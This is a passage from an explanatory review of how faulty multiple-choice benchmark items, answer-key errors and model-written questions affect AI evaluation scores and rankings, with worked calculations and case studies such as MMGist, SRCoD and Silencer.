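The agent also finds more faults when it has more evidence. Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks a second time, adding records of models attempting the tasks. On average, the first audit, which lacked those records, had identified only 53% of the tasks in which the second found major faults. The headline rates come from audits without the records.

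### Sending doubtful items to people

If people make the final decision on flagged questions, a developer can accept a fair number of false alarms. The greater risk is then that the model passes a faulty question, because nobody may look at it again.

Hur, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MELON*, used this method for a test in which models search for long videos that match written descriptions of several events. A language model had written the descriptions from existing captions and questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the descriptions and their stated times with the 3,600 test videos and flagged 617 videos (17.1%). Three annotators then reviewed each flagged video:

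| Annotators' votes | Videos |
|---|---|
| All three wanted a change | 434 |
| Two wanted a change | 59 |
| Two wanted to keep it as it was | 26 |
| All three wanted to keep it | 98 |

At least two annotators wanted a change in 493 cases, so about 80% of the flags were justified. Hur and colleagues also checked 100 of the videos that Gemini had passed and found that 97 had no errors. They took this as evidence that Gemini finds most errors, but the share of passed videos that are clean isn't recall, which is the share of faulty videos that Gemini flagged. If 3% of all 2,983 unflagged videos contain errors, Gemini missed about 89 and found roughly 85% of the faulty ones. Because the sample had only 100 videos, recall could plausibly be from 66% to 94%.

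*iWorld-Bench* (Fang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that generate video in response to movement commands, took a more cautious approach. It used GPT-4o to label 330,000 clips with details such as the setting, weather and visible objects. Three models from other families, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Qwen-VL-Max and Kimi-K2.5, then each judged whether the labels were accurate overall. If any of them judged the labels inaccurate, the clip went to a person.

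Requiring all three models to approve a label sent 61,380 clips (18.6%) to human reviewers, who changed the labels of only about 3,900 (6.35%). A majority vote would have sent far fewer, because two of the three models had approved the labels of 49,830 of these clips. The model checks cost about $2,800, and ten volunteers spent about 1,200 hours on the human review.

The volunteers also examined 10,000 clips that all three models had approved, and passed every one. Taken at face value, this means that fewer than about 0.03% of the approved clips have faulty labels. That rate would be surprisingly low, since the labels include lists of at least 15 objects and Saito and colleagues found errors in 8.2% of GPT-4o's caption sentences. The volunteers spent about one minute per clip on average and, like the models, may have accepted labels that were accurate overall but wrong in some details. That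 standard is adequate for choosing a varied set of clips, but too lenient for an answer key to questions about individual objects.

### Estimating whether an item needs its image

Developers can check an item by examining how models answer it, rather than asking a model to judge it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* with a method called SRCoD, which estimates whether a test-taker who can see the answer options also needs the image, the question, both, or either one.

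The method first uses a statistical estimator to judge how much information about the answer comes from the image alone, the text alone, either of them, or only the two together. It then collects answers from 14 models that see both the image and the question, only one of them, or neither. A statistical model combines the two kinds of evidence. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

*P* = σ[Σ(*aθ* − *b*)],

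where *θ* is the ability of the model being tested, *a* is how strongly the item depends on that ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The sum always includes a basic term. It adds a term for the image if the model sees it, another for the question, and a fourth if the model sees both. The estimate from the item's content guides the fit, with more influence when it clearly favours one label.

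The method then calculates four probabilities for a model of average ability: *p*₀ with only the options, *p*ᵢ with the image added, *p*_q with the question added, and *p*_b with both. These produce four scores, and the highest determines the label. Suppose that for "What is the woman holding?" the probabilities are 0.30, 0.85, 0.35 and 0.90:

| Label | Score | Result for this item |
|---|---|---|
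| Either is enough | Lower of *p*ᵢ and *p*_q, minus *p*₀ | 0.05 |
| The image is enough | *p*ᵢ minus the higher of *p*_q and *p*₀ | 0.50 |
| The question is enough | *p*_q minus the higher of *p*ᵢ and *p*₀ | −0.50 |
| Both are needed | *p*_b minus the higher of *p*ᵢ and *p*_q | 0.05 |

The image is enough here because the folded umbrella is the only option that appears in the photograph. An item needs its image if it receives this label or "both are needed".

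Zhang and colleagues collected human labels for 1,000 items from SEED-Bench to test SRCoD. They first kept only items that most people answered correctly when given both the image and the question. Five people then tried each item without the image, and five tried it without the question. If at least three of the five chose the answer marked correct, the item counted as answerable without the missing part.

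Some questions that passed SEED-Bench's original filter could be answered without their images. One asks what colour a sidewalk is, and people could guess "gray". Another asks which object has a green blanket on its back. The options are a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building, and only the horse is a sensible choice. But people needed both the image and the question to find the colour of a chair next to a blue couch.

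SRCoD gave the same label as people to 68.5% of the 1,000 SEED-Bench items, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier method and 25.0% for random labels. Labels based on comparing the models' accuracy with and without each part matched people's on 38.8%. SRCoD may do better at deciding only whether an item needs its image, because some of its errors could be confusions between the two labels that require one.

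The human labels also contain some noise. If five people guess independently among four options, at least three will choose the key about 10% of the time. People can also differ in background knowledge, so one group may be able to answer a question without the image when another group could not.

The labels also held for models that were not used to make them. Zhang and colleagues fitted SRCoD again without any of the Qwen models. On the SEED-Bench items that this version labelled as needing both the image and the question, the Qwen models were 15 percentage points more accurate when given both than when given either alone. For the Ministral family, the gain was 23 points.

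SRCoD assumes that the answer key is correct. The keys in this test were the answers most people had chosen, but a wrong key could produce a wrong result. If the key to the bus stop counting question is "one", models that count both people will score worse with the photograph than without it, and SRCoD could classify the question as answerable from its text alone.

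## How do faulty questions and the choice of question writer change scores and rankings?

Wrong answer keys cost a strong model more than a weak one, because the strong model gives the true answer more often. Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key, *p* a model's accuracy on the other items, and *k* the probability that it chooses the wrong key when there is one. Its score is

*S* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *ek*.

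Suppose 8% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong answer marked as correct. One model answers 95% of the other questions correctly and picks the marked answer on 5% of the faulty ones, so it scores 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 87.8%. Another model answers 85% of the other questions correctly and picks the marked answer on 10% of the faulty ones, so it scores 79.0%. The gap between the models is 8.8 points on the full benchmark, compared with 10 points on the questions without errors.

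If 8% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that reads every picture correctly and never matches a wrong key would score 92%. To score 95%, it would have to match at least three of every eight wrong keys, so a very high score can be a bad sign. Adding items of the same quality makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove the distortion.

For two models, the difference in score is

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (1 − *e*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂) + *e*(*k*₁ − *k*₂).

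The weaker model comes out ahead if

*k*₂ − *k*₁ > (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(1 − *e*)/*e*.

With 8% wrong keys, (1 − *e*)/*e* is 11.5, so a model that is one point worse overtakes a better one if its rate of matching the wrong keys, *k*, is more than 11.5 points higher, for example 17% against the better model's 5%. A difference in *k* can't reverse a lead of more than 8.7 points. With 2% wrong keys, that limit falls to about two points, but the leading models on a benchmark are often closer than that.

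Models can differ in *k* for several reasons. The wrong "yes" keys in POPE favoured models that tended to answer "yes", so correcting them changed the order of the top models. A model that has memorised a public benchmark will match the wrong keys as well as the right ones. A model may also make the same mistakes as the question writer.

Other faults also bring scores closer together. If two options are correct but only one is marked as correct, a model that recognises both will still lose the mark about half the time. If the wording gives away the answer to 10% of the items, and two models exploit it equally well, a 10-point gap between them shrinks to nine. Rankings can also change, as they did when BenchMarker's developers removed badly written items.

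### Why hard items contain more faults

Developers who want a harder benchmark often keep only the questions that a strong model fails. This also keeps most of the questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys. A model that is right on 90% of the sound items fails 95 of the 950. If it also misses 90% of the wrong keys, it fails 45 of those 50. The filtered benchmark has 140 items, and 45 of them (32%) are faulty, up from 5%. In general, the share is

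*e*(1 − *k*) / [*e*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)].

Using a better model as the filter makes the problem worse:

| Filter model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of kept items with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 190 | 45 | 19% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 98% | 19 | 45 | 70% |

On the 140 items in the middle row, a model that always gave the true answer would score 68%. Developers who saw that score might wrongly conclude that the model had plenty of room to improve.

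Items that every model fails are even more suspect. Three sources show how often such items are faulty. The first is MMGist, the collection of items from 18 visual benchmarks. The second is *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026), in which five language models wrote multiple-choice questions about wine using facts from official registers, journals and Wikipedia. The third is *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested models on 3,076 questions from four text-only medical benchmarks.

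| Test | Models or settings tested | Items that all of them failed | Share of those judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMGist | 12 | 695 | 27.8% |
| OenoBench | 16 | 97 | 56% |
| Medical benchmarks | 12 | 107 | 61% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers used different standards. A language model produced the medical figure, which includes questions with a second defensible answer. But all three rates are far higher than a developer would expect in a random sample. Khudov removed 54 of the 97 wine questions as defective, because the answer key was wrong, every option was correct or two options were the same. Another nine were removed after a borderline review, leaving only 34 that were classed as truly hard.

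### Three filters on 23,250 items

Yuan and colleagues built MMGist by putting their 23,250 items through three filters:

1. **Answerable without the image.** Five models answered each item eight times from the text alone. The researchers removed yes/no items if more than 80% of the answers were correct, and other items if more than 50% were. This left 13,785.
2. **Too easy.** Twelve models answered each remaining item eight times with the image. The researchers removed items with an average accuracy above 90%, which left 8,831.
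3. **Faulty.** Five rules picked out 5,477 suspicious items. Some were items that all 12 models had failed, or on which most answers agreed on something other than the key. On others, the answers were widely scattered or the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most replies. Five models judged each item, saw one another's verdicts and judged it again. People then reviewed the items that at least three of the five still considered faulty, and confirmed 1,569. Removing these left 7,262.

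The first two filters raised the share of faulty items, as expected from the calculation above. The 1,569 faulty items were 17.8% of those that reached the third filter but only 6.7% of the original pool. The rate in the pool may have been somewhat higher, because nobody looked for faults among the 14,419 items already removed. Wrong keys were probably rare among those items, since the models' answers had mostly matched the keys.

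In the third filter, judges see one another's verdicts before voting again, so they may agree more without any new evidence. The five judges are also among the 27 models that MMGist ranks. If they shared a mistake about a sound item, they could vote to remove it, which would raise their own scores. The human review reduces this risk, but it covered only the items that the judges had flagged.

The average score of the 27 models fell from 62.0% on the full pool to 41.7% on MMGist, a drop of 20.3 points. Much of the drop results directly from the method, because the first two filters remove items that models answer correctly. Scores would therefore fall even if every removed item were sound. Removing items with wrong answer keys raises scores. The 20.3-point drop combines the effects of all three filters, so it doesn't measure how much faulty items had inflated the original scores.

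Scores fell much more on expert knowledge (from 72.9% to 40.3%), where models can often answer from what they have learned, than on visual logic (from 31.1% to 22.5%).

The order of the models barely changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The top three stayed in place, and 21 of the 27 models moved by at most one place. However, rank correlation is not very sensitive to changes near the top of a long list. If the top three of 27 models were reversed and the rest stayed in place, the correlation would still be 0.998.

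GPT-5 fell from fifth place to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd. GPT-5's original lead was tiny, at 70.0% against 69.6% for each of the next three models. On MMGist, the same four models span 4.3 points and GPT-5 ranks last among them. The filtering therefore had little effect on the order of models that were far apart, but it reordered some that had been nearly tied.

Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist separates models 78% better, measured by the standard deviation of the scores divided by the average score. The average fell by a third, which raises this ratio even if the models are no further apart. The models did move further apart, but by much less than 78%. The standard deviation rose by about 20%, and the gap between the top five and bottom five models widened from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

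### An audit of medical answer keys

Nananukul and Kejriwal examined answer keys separately from the other faults. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys for 612 of their 3,076 medical questions without seeing any other model's answers. It answered each question itself before rating the key. Whenever it rejected a key, a second reviewer was told to defend the published answer, and the key stayed flagged only if that reviewer also rejected it.

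| Questions | Audited | Flags that stood |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 models were wrong | 107 | 65 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All 12 models were right (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

The audit judged only 22 of the 125 flagged answer keys to be simply wrong. Three were out of date, 37 had an equally defensible alternative, and 63 belonged to ambiguous or otherwise flawed questions. No clinician confirmed these judgments, so they are better evidence that a question needs review than evidence that its key is wrong.

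Agreement among models was a useful warning that the answer key might be wrong, but it was far from proof. All 12 models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. The audit still upheld the key on 35 of those 94.

Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points but separated only one tied pair. Most of the rise came from 65 questions that every model had failed, so removing them could not change the order. Removing the other 60 could, and it separated DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had both scored 86.83%. Flash then led by 89.87% to 89.56%. These scores imply that Pro had matched the answer key on 28 of the 60 questions and Flash on only 19. In the original scores, Pro's higher *k* had offset Flash's slightly higher *p*.

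An audit like this one is likely to raise scores because it mainly checks questions where models' answers differ from the key. It would miss a wrong key that the leading models all match because they make the same mistake or have memorized it. The clean sample of 60 is too small to rule this out, so up to about 5% of the 1,448 questions that every model answered "correctly" could still be faulty. The audit also left out more than 1,000 questions that fell into none of the three groups.

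### Models tested on their own questions

A language model that writes a wrong key by mistake may well repeat the mistake when it takes the test, which would give it a higher *k* in the formula than other models. Suppose 8% of the keys are wrong, and the writer repeats 70% of these mistakes while another model makes 10% of them. The writer then gains 0.08 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 4.8 percentage points over an equally able model. It might also gain from familiar wording or from choosing subjects it knows well.

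Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this advantage on text-only tests (this is a different Yuan from the one who led MMGist). Seven models each wrote a test in mathematics and another in language understanding, and then took all of them. Since some tests are harder than others, the researchers used a relative score, which is a model's score divided by the average score of a set of reference models. They defined self-bias as

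*B* = *R*(own test) − *R*(human-made test),

where *R* is the relative score. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. For example, suppose a model scores exactly as well as the reference models on the human-made test. With a self-bias of 0.103, it would score about 77% on its own test when the reference models average 70%.

To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time:

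| Possible source | What they tested | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model reworded human questions; the keys stayed the same | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model wrote the questions; OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | The model supplied the keys to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| All together | The model wrote both questions and keys | 0.103 | 0.058 |

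The three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but wrong answer keys are clearly the largest. The human-made tests are an imperfect baseline because some models appear to have trained on them, which raises their scores there and makes their self-bias look smaller.

The researchers then tried several remedies. The question writers pooled their topic lists, reworded one another's questions, and rechecked their answer keys against other models' answers. In mathematics, these steps only reduced the self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining questions from several writers in one test brought it down to 0.022, and giving more weight to the less biased writers reduced it to 0.014. Across all the tasks and methods they tried, the full set of remedies cut the average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and added about 30% to the cost. The average correlation with the results of human-made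 tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

Most of the improvement therefore came from mixing the writers. Mixing reduces each writer's advantage but leaves many wrong answer keys in place. According to o3-mini, the share of correct keys only rose from 87.7% to 89.2%. If three models each write a third of the questions, each has an advantage on its own third, while a model from a fourth company has no such advantage.

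### Bias without an answer key

A test can favour the model that wrote it, even when that model doesn't supply the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little online material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated all the texts into English, and the researchers ranked the translations from first to third. They subtracted each model's average place on the other two models' texts from its average place on its own, so a negative number means that the model did better on its own texts.

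| Who scored the translations | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate scoring program | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| The model that wrote the test | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Each model ranked up to a quarter of a place higher when it had written the texts, with a separate scorer. The advantage grew when the writer also did the scoring, and each model then ranked itself first. A multiple-choice benchmark doesn't need a judge to score the answers, but the model that writes the answer key still decides which answers count as correct.

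The bias seems to come from repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, each model reused a few patterns of its own, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times. The bias was smaller with the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts than with the 50 least varied. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, they repeated themselves less and the bias from writing the texts was close to zero. This suggests that familiar wording may matter little in an ordinary English benchmark, though translation is a very different task from answering questions about images.

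### Hard questions and misleading averages

The simplest check for self-bias is to compare a model's score on its own questions with its score on the rest. Khudov did this with wine questions, counting a question as a model's own if any model from the same family had written it. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions written by Claude than on the rest. OpenAI's showed no clear difference, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on questions written by Gemini.

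Gemini's questions were harder for every model, so the Google result doesn't mean that Gemini was biased against itself. A fair comparison uses the drop in each group's score on those questions. In an invented example, Google's models score 70% on Gemini's questions and 78% on the rest, while other companies' models score 64% and 75%. Google's models lose eight points and the others lose 11, so Gemini's questions favour Google's models by three points after allowing for difficulty.

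Claude's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models, which is much better evidence of self-bias. Claude wrote 19% of the questions, so an advantage of 9 to 10 points on those adds nearly two points to its overall score. The four leading models were within about three points of one another, so this could change their order. Dividing the questions among five writers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

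An average across models can also hide large differences. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of agents that use online tools, found that models scored on average only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family. But GLM-5.1 completed 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. GPT-5.4 mini did 28.2 points better on its family's tasks, while two other models did more than 18 points worse on theirs. These figures don't account for differences in task difficulty, so they may overstate the bias in either direction. Without its family's tasks, GLM-5.1 would drop from a clear second place to level with the third-placed model.

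### What carries over to tests written from captions

These measurements come from tests without images. If one model describes the images and another writes the questions, a test written from captions may favour both.

Suppose the answer key for a question about the yellow raincoat says "orange" because the caption got the colour wrong. When the captioning model is tested on the same photograph, it and models related to it may also choose "orange". Captioning models are particularly poor at spotting their own errors, which makes a repeat of the error more likely. The question writer worked from the caption without the photograph, so there is no particular reason to expect models related to it to make the same mistake.

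In an invented example, misread images make 4% of the answer keys wrong. If the captioning model repeats 60% of those errors and other models happen to choose the same wrong answer 15% of the time, the captioning model gains 1.8 points on the other models. Having people correct the keys would remove this advantage, but the captioning model could still benefit from having determined which parts of the picture the questions can cover.

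Models related to the question writer may also score higher if they make the same guesses it does about things the caption leaves out, such as who owns the dog under the bench. Language models also tend to write similar distractors, so they may be better at recognising one another's wrong options. The text-only studies don't show how large either effect would be in a visual test.

Direct evidence from tests with images or video is weaker. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), which presents a test of knowledge about images, used Qwen, GPT and Gemini models to help write its questions. In a small check, one model did not do significantly better on the questions it had written. The paper treats this as support for the test's fairness, but a small check can easily miss a real advantage. With 200 questions in each group and accuracy around 80%, the difference would have to be about eight percentage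 points to be statistically significant.

*Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) uses rankings to argue that its video test isn't biased toward Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drafted the questions. Gemini came first at counting but only sixth at listing the things to be counted, and the paper argues that a biased test would have put it at or near the top in both. But a ranking on one test can't show how Gemini would have done without any advantage from drafting the questions. It might have come tenth at listing on a test written by someone else, and its lead at counting was only 0.6 points.

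It may be easier to prevent the bias than to measure it. In *SOMA* (2026), a test on body movements in video, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates. The keys and distractors are taken from existing annotations by rule, so Gemini's mistakes can't become answer keys. The developers also remove any question that Gemini and at least one of three other models answer correctly without the video.

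A developer could measure both kinds of bias by having three models caption the same images and three models write questions from each set of captions, which would produce nine tests. If a model did better than expected on the tests based on its own captions, regardless of which model wrote the questions, the captions would be the likely cause. People could then correct the answer keys and score the models again. Any advantage that disappeared would have come from the wrong keys, and any that remained would have come from the wording or choice of questions.

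For an existing benchmark, developers can at least report each model's score without the items that its own family helped to make, as *DynamicMCPBench* does. The models are then scored on different sets of items, and some sets may be harder than others. To compare two models fairly, a developer can score both on only the items that neither model's family captioned or wrote.
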